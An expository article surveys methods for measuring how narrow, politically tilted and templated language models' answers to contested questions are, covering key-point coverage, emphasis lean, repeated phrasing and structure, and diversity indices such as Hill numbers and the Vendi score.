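On capital punishment, the list has five key points for each side. The points for abolition are that state killing is wrong in principle, harms disadvantaged people, cannot be undone, wastes resources and fails to deter crime. The points against abolition are that executions help victims' families, suit the worst crimes, are proportionate, prevent crime and save money. An answer that covered only deterrence would include at most two of the ten points.

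The procedure favours common arguments, because the debater chose the points that crowd workers seemed most likely to make and the matching rule removed the rarer ones. One crowd worker opposed human cloning, arguing that the world is already overpopulated. No key point covers this, so a model that made the same argument would get no credit. Of the crowd's arguments, 72.5% clearly matched a key point, 4.7% matched none, and the annotators were divided about the rest.

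### Six lengths and three verdicts

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan turned each of the 28 proposals into a neutral question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" They asked for an answer at a ninth-grade reading level, without a title and not in the first person. The word limit was 50, 100, 150, 200, 1,000 or none. They put every question to eight models five times at each of these six settings, for a total of 28 × 6 × 8 × 5 = 6,720 requests. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused some questions about prostitution or choosing a baby's sex, leaving 6,645 answers.

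A model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then compared each answer with every key point on its topic and gave one of three verdicts. A key point is asserted if the answer makes it as a distinct claim, dismissed if the answer mentions it only to counter it, and absent otherwise. A concession can still count as an assertion. "Critics worry about cost, and the worry is a fair one" asserts the point about cost, while "Critics worry about cost, but uniforms are cheap" dismisses it.

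Two people independently checked 200 of these verdicts. The judge agreed with them (Cohen's kappa 0.90 and 0.89) slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.85). Dismissals were the hardest to recognise. When the judge's verdict was dismissal, the two people agreed with it 80% and 82% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. The results on dismissal are therefore less certain than the results about which arguments the answers assert.

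### How many arguments the answers leave out

Coverage in this study is the share of a topic's key points that an answer asserts, averaged over repeated answers and then over topics. It rose with the word limit for every model, but no model exceeded 58.4%, even with a limit of 1,000 words.

Few models came close to the word limit. At the 1,000-word limit, average answer length ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's coverage was 8.7 percentage points higher than Grok's at that limit, mostly because its answers were longer. Among answers of 300 to 500 words, coverage ranged only from 41.5% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 49.5% for GPT-4o.

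Extra length also brought diminishing returns. Claude asserted 31.0% of the key points in answers of up to 100 words and 57.4% in answers of 700 to 1,000 words. With no length limit, the models' answers averaged between 181 and 441 words, so a user who doesn't specify a length will usually get well under the maximum coverage.

Some of the missing key points may repeat points that the answers did include. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) examined three topics that were added to a later version of ArgKP using the same method. Their annotators could remove nearly half the key points without losing a distinct idea. On compulsory childhood vaccination, for example, a single claim that vaccination saves lives replaced separate claims that vaccines work, protect others and stop diseases from spreading.

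The 28 older topics contain similar overlaps. For example, the key points against austerity include that it lowers growth and that it prolongs recessions. If redundancy on these topics were as high as on the three later ones, an answer that made every distinct argument once, and matched one key point with each, would score only about 53%. Such an answer would probably score higher in practice, because a broadly worded sentence can match several overlapping points. The 58.4% ceiling shows that answers omit many listed points, but it doesn't measure how many different reasons they omit.

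Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not score human essays on the same list, so it is also unclear how many key points a person would include in 400 words. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) did compare human and model writing in *Argument Collapse*, but they measured how often arguments were unique. In debates from the *New York Times*, 65.3% of the main arguments in human responses were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of those in language models' essays. Their collection has far more model essays than human ones, which may account for part of the gap.

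### Shortening as a test of priority

A model may include an argument in a 1,000-word answer only because it has room. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested this by shortening the answers, assuming that a model drops the least important material first.

The method of shortening summaries to see what a model keeps comes from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), in which 13 models summarised documents in 10 to 200 words. For medical trials, even ten-word summaries usually gave the study's focus, while statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Each model made similar choices when it summarised the same document again. But these choices matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly, and asking a model what mattered did not reveal what it would keep. Shortening is therefore a good way to find out what a model prioritises,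 but not whether those priorities are right.

For contested questions, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan sorted each model's key points into four tiers, using word limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. A key point meets the threshold at a limit if at least three of the five answers assert it. Core points meet the threshold at all four limits, and contextual points meet it at only some. Marginal points appear at least once but never meet it. The counts in the second column are invented.

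| Tier | Answers out of 5 asserting the point at 50, 100, 150 and 200 words | Share of key points, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 3, 4, 5, 5 | 13.4% to 22.2% |
| Contextual | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 22.2% to 29.9% |
| Marginal | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 17.1% to 28.0% |
| Absent | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25.5% to 34.6% |

Topics have about nine key points on average, so each model has only one or two core arguments per topic. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan advise against treating a small core as a sign that a model is more selective, because the models with the smallest cores tended to be those whose choice of arguments varied most between repeated answers (a rank correlation of −0.85). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest core, at 13.4%, partly because it was inconsistent. The shares also depend on the threshold. If a core point has to appear in four of the five answers, they fall to between 7.3% and 16.9%, and the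 order of the models changes considerably.

The absent tier is better evidence of narrowness. It contains the key points that a model never asserted in 20 short answers to the same question, five at each limit, and it makes up between a quarter and a third of all key points. The model may have raised some of these points only to dismiss them, and longer answers may include others. But a user who wants a brief answer can't expect to find these arguments by asking again.

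### Measuring space, order and dismissal

To measure how much space each argument gets, the judge first labels every sentence. An argument sentence gives a reason for or against the proposal, and an editorial sentence expresses the answer's own position. A structural sentence organises the text or is noncommittal, as in "There is no easy answer." The judge then assigns the words in argument sentences to key points. A word that serves two points, such as "uniforms" in "uniforms reduce bullying and improve focus", counts half towards each.

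The space for a key point *a* is:

*S*(*a*) = (words that express only *a*) + the sum, over shared spans, of (words in the span) / (number of points that share it)

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use "elaboration" to mean the share of an answer's words given to a key point. Suppose a 200-word answer has 30 words only on the fact that an execution cannot be undone, and another ten that serve both this point and a second one. The ten shared words are split equally, so the first point gets 30 + 10/2 = 35 words, and its elaboration is 35/200 = 17.5%. Hedges such as "might", connecting words, and arguments outside the list do not count towards any key point.

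The two human annotators approved the judge's sorting of words in 88% and 89% of the sentences they checked. This test was more lenient than the one for verdicts, because the annotators saw the judge's labels before deciding whether those were correct.

Arguments made up about two-thirds of the words in each model's answers, but the eight models differed in how they used the rest. Although the questions were neutral, about 23% of the words from Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 were in editorial sentences, compared with 10% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest share of words in structural sentences, also 23%.

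The space measure also shows how little text a covered argument may get. At the 50-word limit, the average key point in Claude's answers took up 12% of the text, or about six words. At the 1,000-word limit, it took up only 4%, but this came to about 35 words because the answers were much longer. Coverage counts the six-word and 35-word versions equally, as one asserted argument, though a reader new to the argument will probably not understand it from six words.

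Two further measures compare the sides directly. Position is the side whose argument comes first in an answer. Assertion asymmetry is the change in each side's share of the space when researchers stop counting arguments that the answer dismisses. Suppose one side gets 60 words and the other gets 40, but 20 of those 40 describe an argument that the answer dismisses. Leaving out those 20 words raises the first side's share from 60% to 75%, so counting them made the division look more even than it was.

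### Which side gets the emphasis

Coverage and the four tiers measure narrowness, regardless of which side the missing arguments support. Lean requires a separate calculation because a model can be narrow without leaning, as with the hypothetical model whose death penalty essays discussed only deterrence.

To measure lean, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed the sides of each debate on two political axes. The social axis runs from libertarian, meaning individual freedom, to authoritarian, meaning social order and collective authority. The economic axis runs from left, meaning a larger role for the state, to right, meaning freer markets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o labelled the topics independently, and the researchers kept only labels that both models gave and that passed a manual check. Nineteen topics have a social label and nine have an economic one, and two of these topics have both.

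The labels do not correspond neatly to American party politics. The libertarian side includes support for legal cannabis and the abolition of capital punishment, but also for gun rights and homeschooling. The left side of the economic axis includes subsidies for space exploration.

A model's coverage tilt is the average rate at which it asserts key points, counting libertarian or left points as positive and authoritarian or right points as negative. The priority tilt gives core, contextual, marginal and absent points weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the elaboration tilt uses each point's share of the answer. The list of key points has slightly more on the positive sides, with 89 libertarian to 83 authoritarian and 41 left to 36 right. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan therefore compare each tilt with a baseline for equal treatment of every key point, which is +0.040 on the social axis and +0.063 on the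 economic one.

All eight models tilted libertarian and left on coverage, priority and elaboration. The only tilt below its baseline was Grok 4's economic tilt for coverage, which was about +0.015, or 0.048 below. Grok's left tilt on this measure therefore reflects the make-up of the list and not a preference for left arguments. The table gives each model's distance above the baseline for priority and elaboration, and how often its answers opened with a libertarian or left argument.

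| Model | Priority, social | Priority, economic | Elaboration, social | Elaboration, economic | Opens libertarian | Opens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.202 | +0.055 | +0.113 | +0.191 | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.322 | +0.116 | +0.175 | +0.314 | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | +0.305 | +0.157 | +0.276 | +0.373 | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| Grok 4 | +0.261 | +0.026 | +0.185 | +0.098 | 58.3% | 52.3% |
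| Gemma 4 31B | +0.230 | +0.159 | +0.141 | +0.280 | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +0.251 | +0.174 | +0.254 | +0.278 | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | +0.272 | +0.146 | +0.161 | +0.254 | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.274 | +0.099 | +0.198 | +0.202 | 65.5% | 58.9% |

The social lean is stronger in what models keep when answers get shorter, and the economic lean is stronger in how much space they give arguments. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan report the measures separately because a single emphasis score would hide this difference.

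On average, 62.5% of answers on social topics opened with a libertarian argument, and 57.3% of answers on economic topics opened with a left one. The economic figure is weak evidence of a lean because the left side supports six of the nine economic proposals as worded. A model that always began with the case for the proposal would open with a left argument 67% of the time, whatever its politics. On social topics, the libertarian side supports 10 of the 19 proposals, so the same habit would produce libertarian openings only 53% of the time and can't explain the 62.5%.

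Models may well treat the two sides of a proposal differently for reasons other than politics. In *Clash of Languages*, models hedged 0.43 points more on a five-point scale when arguing against a proposition than when arguing for it, and the "for" side had no fixed political direction. A similar pattern could inflate the economic tilts in the ArgKP study, since most of its economic proposals come from the left. Researchers could test for this by asking each question in both directions, for example whether to keep intellectual property rights as well as whether to abolish them.

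Dismissals add to the libertarian lean on the social axis. Answers that opened with an authoritarian argument dismissed it 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for libertarian openings. Assertion asymmetry on this axis was positive for all eight models, averaging +0.07, so leaving out dismissed arguments moved the division of space further towards the libertarian side. On the economic axis it averaged only +0.03, and for Claude and Grok it pointed slightly to the right.

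### What the lean depends on

The social results are more reliable than the economic ones, which come from only nine topics. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan estimate uncertainty from the variation among the five repeated answers. This measures how consistently a model answers the same questions, but not whether nine other economic topics would produce the same lean. Grok's economic lean is doubtful even by this measure, because its tilts for priority and elaboration are both within one standard deviation of the baseline.

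Political lean can also vary widely between topics. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, most of the models' default answers pleased conservatives more than liberals on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech, despite the overall liberal lean. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

Four of the eight models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, date from 2025 or earlier. The other four are newer open-weight models that lean in the same direction, so the pattern isn't confined to old systems. All the questions were in English.

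Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan stress that they measure how models distribute emphasis, not whether the emphasised arguments are sound. If the evidence that executions deter crime is weak, an answer that raises and rejects the claim may serve readers better than one that gives deterrence equal space. That rejection would still count towards a libertarian lean in the tilt measure. Dismissal is harder to defend on a question that depends more on values, such as whether murderers deserve to die.

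People also don't give every key point equal emphasis when they argue. When Bar-Haim and colleagues matched the crowd's arguments for banning homeschooling to key points, they matched 61 to the point that ordinary schools develop social skills and nine to the point that ordinary schools teach better. A model that gave these two points equal space would satisfy the study's baseline but misrepresent how often people make each one. Researchers could use the counts in ArgKP to compute a second baseline from the crowd's emphasis and check whether the models lean relative to that.

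Measuring this emphasis does not show how much it influences readers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an assistant slipped arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary use of it for two months, and their views changed little. A single conversation that openly argued against a person's existing view moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. A slanted answer to a direct question falls between these two cases, because the user has asked about the topic but may not realise that the answer favours a side.

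## Templating: repeated structure across answers

A model can give both sides fair emphasis and still organise every answer the same way. In the familiar layout, the answer opens by calling the issue complex, gives one paragraph to supporters' views and another to critics', and closes with a sentence about weighing the two. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a Google model's neutral answer about the death penalty, which presented strong arguments from both sides and concluded that "there is no widespread consensus on this issue". Neutral answers like this were more likely to contain words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides".

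Repetition only appears across many answers, so someone who asks a single question can't tell whether the layout is a template. Answers can repeat exact phrases, such as "supporters argue that"; grammatical patterns filled with different words; or the order of argumentative moves, such as a concession followed by a rebuttal. Researchers measure each kind of repetition separately because a model can vary its phrases while keeping the same order of moves.

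### Repeated phrases

*Self-repetition* counts the word sequences that an answer shares with other answers. As *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) defines it, a program takes every run of four words in an answer and counts how many other answers contain that run. If *N*ᵢ is the count for the *i*-th run, the answer's score is:

self-repetition = log(*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₖ + 1)

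Suppose one answer in a set of 100 shares "on the other hand" with 60 others, "both sides raise important" with 39 others, and nothing else. Its score is log(60 + 39 + 1) = log(100), or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. The score for the whole set is the average of the answers' scores.

A faster method uses gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files. When gzip meets a phrase that it has already stored, it replaces the phrase with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. Researchers join all the answers into one file and compute:

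compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A 100-kilobyte file that compresses to 40 kilobytes has a compression ratio of 2.5. If it compresses to 25 kilobytes, the ratio is 4, which indicates more repetition.

Length distorts both measures. In the same paper's test on news, full articles by journalists averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36. The articles look more repetitive than the summaries mainly because they are longer. Summaries written by people are a fairer comparison because they averaged 52 words. Their ratio was 2.28, slightly below GPT-4's. The paper recommends always reporting length, along with the compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, a score for how much each pair of texts overlaps.

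None of these scores would connect "critics worry about cost" with "opponents complain about noise", although the two sentences have the same grammar.

### Repeated grammar

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) finds such patterns by replacing every word with a part-of-speech tag. It defines a syntactic template as a sequence of tags that recurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts, and it searches for sequences of four to eight tags. For example, "A serious concern about the national budget" and "a moral case against the ultimate punishment" both match the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

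At least one of the common six-tag templates appeared in 95% of models' summaries of film reviews, compared with 38% of texts by people. The gap was only five percentage points for systematic reviews of medical evidence (88% and 83%), because people also write these reviews to a formula. A human baseline therefore has to come from the same genre. It also has to match in length, because 98% of full news articles contained a template but only 36% of people's short summaries of them did. Shaib and colleagues corrected for length by dividing the number of templates by the number of words, and most models still used more templates per word than people did.

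Making the choice of words more random hardly reduced templating. When the temperature of OLMo, an open model, was raised from 0.8 to 0.95, about 97% of its film summaries still contained a template. OLMo's training data can also be searched, and about three-quarters of its templates appeared in a sample of the text from the first stage of training. The model had learned them by the first saved checkpoint, so post-training can't be the only source of templates.

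Newer studies use full grammatical analysis, which, unlike a sequence of tags, shows how phrases fit inside one another. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) breaks each utterance into rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and counts the rules that utterances share. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions showed more local overlap than people but did not exceed them on a conditional measure of reuse.

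Does the repetition fade as models improve? Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote for the same headlines. One of their measures is the Simpson index, the chance that two grammatical constructions picked at random are of different types. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the *i*-th type, the index is:

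*D* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

The journalists' grammar was more varied than any model's and barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were less varied than the base models of 2023. Gude and colleagues connect this to the newer models avoiding names, dates and measurements, and so using fewer of the constructions that carry them. An answer to a contested question would show the same change if it referred to "some critics" instead of a named group with a specific complaint. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the newer models also differed in size and training data, and they were told to write a news paragraph, whereas the base models continued a text.

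### Repeated order of moves

The layout of supporters, then critics, then a summary is a sequence of functions, so measuring it requires labeling what each sentence does. Here are three invented answers on different topics. C marks a sentence that calls the issue complex, F an argument for the proposal, A an argument against it, E an example, S a summary that takes no side, and V a verdict.

- **Nuclear power:** "Nuclear power is a complex issue (C). Supporters say it produces electricity without burning fossil fuels (F). They add that it works when the wind drops (F). Critics say that new reactors cost too much (A). They also worry about the waste (A). Much depends on how a country weighs cost against climate (S)."
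- **Votes at 16:** "Lowering the voting age raises difficult questions (C). Supporters point out that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax (F). They add that voting early builds a habit (F). Critics reply that most 16-year-olds still depend on their parents (A). The answer turns on what you think a vote is for (S)."
- **Assisted dying:** "Imagine a woman with motor neurone disease who asks her doctor to help her die (E). Changing the law would spare her weeks of pain (F). But other patients might then feel that they ought to ask (A). Doctors could also lose the trust of people who fear being a burden (A). The law should stay as it is (V)."

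The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Pair | Sequences | Edits | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, votes at 16 | CFFAAS, CFFAS | delete an A | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Nuclear power, assisted dying | CFFAAS, EFAAV | replace C and S, delete an F | 3/6 = 0.50 |
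| Votes at 16, assisted dying | CFFAS, EFAAV | replace C, an F and S | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The average distance is 0.42. The answers on nuclear power and votes at 16 share no four-word sequence, so self-repetition would detect no overlap, but their layouts differ by only one edit.

The result depends on the labels. If C and E both counted as "opening" and S and V both counted as "ending", the distance between nuclear power and assisted dying would fall from three edits to one. Order can also have too much influence. Putting the critics of nuclear power first gives CAAFFS, four edits from the original, though a reader would recognise the same layout. One remedy is to report which moves a text contains separately from the order they come in, as Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) do in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*

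Sadallah and colleagues studied introductions to linguistics papers, where authors typically describe a field, point out a gap and announce their own study. They had four models write new introductions to 76 published papers. The most common sequence of three steps appeared in 25% of the human introductions and 57% of those by GPT-5.5. The researchers then gave the models definitions of the possible moves and told them that the moves could come in any order. This made the models more rigid, and GPT-5.5's figure rose to 61%. GPT-5.5 also labelled all the introductions, including its own. It matched experts' labels for the detailed steps 69% of the time, compared with 75% for trained students.

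The best evidence on contested questions comes from the debate essays in *Argument Collapse*. Kim and colleagues labelled each paragraph by its role, such as thesis, support, concession or proposal. In the *New York Times* debates, people followed a supporting paragraph with more support 50.5% of the time and with a proposal 12.3% of the time. For models, the figures were 36.0% and 29.4%. Models were also more likely than people to open with their thesis and end with a proposal. Because these essays argue for a position, the models' template differs from the supporters-and-critics layout, but it is just as recognisable.

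Researchers can also write a template as a pattern and count how many texts fit it. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this for replies to people in distress, which it breaks down into ten tactics. The pattern starts with an optional expression of emotion, continues with any mixture of paraphrasing and reassurance, and then alternates advice or information with further support. It fitted 83% to 90% of replies from three models and 40% of replies by hired writers with a background in psychology. On a fresh set of posts, it fitted 60% to 83% of replies from newer models and 6% of popular Reddit comments. The result therefore depends heavily on which people the models are compared with.

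For contested questions, a similar pattern might be an optional C, then any number of F and A sentences in any order, then an optional S. The invented answers on nuclear power and votes at 16 fit this pattern, but the one on assisted dying does not. A pattern this loose would also fit many essays by people, so a high match rate means little without a human comparison. A closing synthesis is common in people's essays too. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found one in 76% of models' argumentative essays and in 67% and 69% of those by two groups of people, a difference that was not statistically significant.

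Fixed labels may not suit every genre. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model to write the question that each passage implicitly answers, such as "What do opponents fear?", after removing specific names. Two texts have a similar structure if each answers the other's questions. This method agreed with people's matches between passages slightly better than measures of shared words or similar meaning did, but its F1 score was only 0.38, so it is still rough. *QUDsim* found that models reused structures more than people did, even when the content changed.

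Simpler scores can miss this repetition. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) found that in emotional-support conversations, models repeated their moves from one turn to the next at nearly double the human rate. Neither word overlap nor a standard measure of similarity in meaning showed the difference. Researchers can also make answers more alike by wording every question the same way.

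### Whether a shared layout means fewer viewpoints

Suppose a user asks a model about nuclear power 20 times and every answer has the sequence CFFAAS. The user sees four arguments in total if the model always uses the same two for each side, but could see 12 if it chooses two from a set of six for each side every time. The edit distance between any two answers is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

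Kim and colleagues found that asking models for variety changed their arguments much more than their structure. They asked for several essays on one question, with instructions to vary the claims, supporting arguments and flow as widely as possible. Depending on the model, 45% to 82% of the main arguments were then unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% for people. But models still wrote 89.7% of their paragraphs as direct argument, compared with 71.5% for people, who used more explanation and storytelling. A developer who judged these essays by their structure would have missed most of the new arguments.

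Answers can become more uniform in form while becoming more varied in content. In programming tasks, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that models trained on human preferences used less varied syntax and vocabulary than base models, but their valid outputs varied more in meaning. Much of that gain came from producing more valid outputs.

The opposite error is to mistake varied writing for varied viewpoints. A model could answer a question about assisted dying with a story, a letter and a list of questions that differ greatly in wording and layout but all make the same point, that patients may feel pressure to die.

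Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured surface similarity and perspective separately. They used Goodreads book reviews, partly because the opinions are not explicitly political. For each book, they grouped similar sentences from people's reviews into aspects, such as comments on the plot or on how long the author takes to write. They then grouped reviews with similar mixtures of aspects into five perspectives. A model's coverage is the share of these aspects or perspectives that appear in the reviews it writes.

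The team tried a plain request, a higher temperature, and persona prompts, which told the model to write each review as a different person. The table gives some of the results. Sentence similarity compares sentences about the same aspect, and a lower number means more varied writing.

| Model and prompt | Sentence similarity | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1, plain | 0.68 | 41.4% | 35.9% |
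| GPT 4.1, personas | 0.46 | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5, plain | 0.51 | 71.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5, personas | 0.30 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| OLMo2 1B, high temperature | 0.38 | 83.8% | 51.6% |

Reviews by people had a sentence similarity of 0.30 and covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Gemini with personas covered about a third of the perspectives, although its sentences were as varied as people's and it mentioned almost everything they mentioned. GPT 4.1 with a plain prompt covered slightly more perspectives than Gemini, even though its sentences were the most similar of all.

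Across all 15 combinations of model and prompt, the published averages show only a weak correlation between sentence similarity and perspective coverage (about −0.22), and almost none between aspect coverage and perspective coverage. For four of the five models, however, the prompts that produced less similar sentences also led to answers that covered more perspectives. A surface score such as sentence similarity may therefore help a developer compare two settings of one model, but it is a poor way to rank different models.

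In this study, a "perspective" is a mixture of topics rather than a position with a reason. Two reviewers who discuss the plot and the ending in equal measure could count as sharing a perspective even if one admired the ending for its courage and the other for its realism. The measure may also pick up templating. Someone who posts "Hated the ending" covers one topic, while a model that always writes a few sentences on plot, characters and style will produce similar mixtures every time. Part of the gap between 33.8% and 97.6% may come from this standard format, and the gap could be larger or smaller for political answers.

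A template can also narrow an answer directly if it has too few slots, which matters more here than whether the model reuses the template. In the car-free streets example, a layout with one paragraph for supporters and one for critics has no obvious place for residents who want exemptions, so the model has to omit their view or present it as a weaker form of support. OvertonBench found at least three viewpoints on every question, so two slots will often be too few.

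### The case for templates

A fixed layout helps readers find the other side's case and compare answers on two topics, or from two models, point by point. It also gives each side the same amount of space, which anyone can check by counting words. A missing argument is easier to notice when it leaves an empty paragraph under "critics say" than when it is left out of a free-flowing essay. Medical reviews written by people also follow a formula, and their readers benefit from finding the same kind of evidence in the same place.

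People also tend to like templated answers. In Stray and colleagues' approval experiment, the balanced answer had a fixed layout and most often came closest to maximum equal approval. Giving both sides equal space did not guarantee this, since one side might have found its arguments weaker or trusted AI less. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that readers rated models' formulaic replies as more empathic than people's (4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71). According to the Stanford article, users were more likely to trust neutrally worded answers and to consider using the model that wrote them.

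These ratings come from people who judged individual answers. Participants in the approval experiment read only four answers each, on different issues. Someone who reads the same layout every day might start to skim it, and ratings of single answers would not show this.

The strongest objection is to empty templates. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes "verdict avoidance" in its grading instructions, meaning a long answer that lists facts about both sides and closes with a line such as "X remains a significant debate". The instructions penalize such answers as unhelpful, even if they show no political bias, and call for a synthesis instead. A model can provide one in the same layout. The answer on nuclear power could end by saying that some critics would accept new reactors if they were cheaper, while others would still object to leaving waste for later generations.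 This ending is a single sentence, like "much depends on how a country weighs cost against climate", but it separates two viewpoints that the word "critics" had merged.

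## Variety across repeated answers and across models

Suppose 100 people ask the same assistant whether a rich country should admit more refugees, and 85 of the answers deal mainly with economics. Each person sees only one answer, so none of them can tell that most answers give similar reasons. Researchers detect this by collecting many answers to one question, grouping them by meaning, then counting the groups and measuring the share of answers in each.

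Researchers can group answers by position, frame, argument or single claim, and the choice affects the result. For example, 100 answers might split evenly between support and opposition but mostly share one frame. Human coders or a model judge can use a codebook to sort answers by frame, but there are usually too many claims for people to sort.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, since revised), Wright, Masud and colleagues sort claims automatically. One language model writes the answers, and another breaks them into single claims, three sentences at a time. A program then groups two claims together if each follows from the other. "Refugees fill vacant jobs" and "Vacant jobs go to refugees" would be in the same group. "Refugees fill vacant nursing jobs" would be in a separate group because it doesn't follow from the more general claim.

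### Entropy and the effective number of groups

Counting the groups gives a frame that appears in one answer the same weight as a frame that appears in 85. Entropy takes the shares into account. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the shares of the *n* groups and ln is the natural logarithm, then:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ln *p*ₙ)

Entropy is 0 when every answer falls into one group, and highest when all groups are equally common. Its scale is hard to interpret, since going from four equally common frames to eight only raises it from 1.39 to 2.08. Ecologists, who face the same problem when they count species, convert it into an effective number of groups. They use a family of measures called Hill numbers, which differ in their order, *q*:

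*D*(*q*) = (*p*₁^*q* + *p*₂^*q* + … + *p*ₙ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

At order 0, the formula gives the number of groups. It is undefined at order 1, but as *q* approaches 1 the result approaches e^*H*, the exponential of the entropy. At order 2, it gives 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is the effective number of frames used earlier to compare Models X and Y. Higher orders give less weight to rare groups.

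Suppose the shares for the 100 answers about refugees are 85% economics and 5% each for legality, morality and security. The entropy is −(0.85 ln 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.59, so the effective number at order 1 is e^0.59 = 1.8. The effective number at order 2 is 1 / (0.85² + 3 × 0.05²) = 1 / 0.73 = 1.4. The table compares this model with three others.

| Shares of the frames | Count (order 0) | Order 1 | Order 2 |
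|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 72%, 28% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sum of the frames' squared shares, 0.73, is the chance that two users get the same frame. Asking again adds less variety than one would expect from the count of four frames. Someone who asks ten times has a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of seeing only the economic frame and a 40% chance of seeing the moral frame at least once.

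The second and third models have the same effective number at order 1, although one has a single dominant frame and the other has a substantial alternative. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore also report the share of answers in the largest category. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and labelled what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and no other comparison came close. The effective number was 1.86, which alone might suggest two rival metaphors.

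### How many answers to collect

Small samples miss rare groups of answers, so they underestimate variety, and they do so more for a varied model than for a repetitive one. After 50 answers, a researcher may have seen every group that a repetitive model produces but only some of those that a varied model produces.

Wright and colleagues correct for this by estimating how complete each sample is. Ecologists call this estimate coverage, but it has nothing to do with coverage of a reference set. If a sample has *n* claims, of which *f*₁ groups contain one claim and *f*₂ groups contain two, then:

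completeness = 1 − (*f*₁ / *n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)

With 100 claims, 20 groups of one and 10 groups of two, completeness is 1 − 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.80, so the next claim has about a 20% chance of being new. Wright and colleagues cut each sample down to the completeness of the least complete sample before comparing models.

### Pooling the answers of several models

Hill numbers can also measure how much variety a second model adds. Suppose Model P uses the economic frame in 85% of its answers and the legal, moral and security frames in 5% each. If Model Q has the same shares, pooling equal numbers of their answers leaves the effective number of frames at 1.8. Model R uses the moral frame in 85% of its answers and the other three in 5% each. Pooling P and R gives shares of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, which raises the effective number to 2.8.

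All three models are equally repetitive on their own. Consulting Q after P adds no new frames, but someone who consults both P and R will usually get two. The ratio of the pooled number to the single-model number is 1.0 for P and Q and about 1.5 for P and R. It would be 2 if the two models had no frames in common.

### Similarity scores and opposed positions

Sorting answers into groups requires a firm boundary between "same" and "different". Many studies avoid this by measuring how similar the answers are. They represent the meaning of each answer as a long list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, and compare embeddings by cosine similarity. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and one near 0 means the texts have little in common. The simplest score is the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

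The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number. Researchers enter the similarity of each pair of answers in a square table, divide every entry by the number of answers, and compute the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These numbers add up to 1 and describe how the answers spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = e^−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ)

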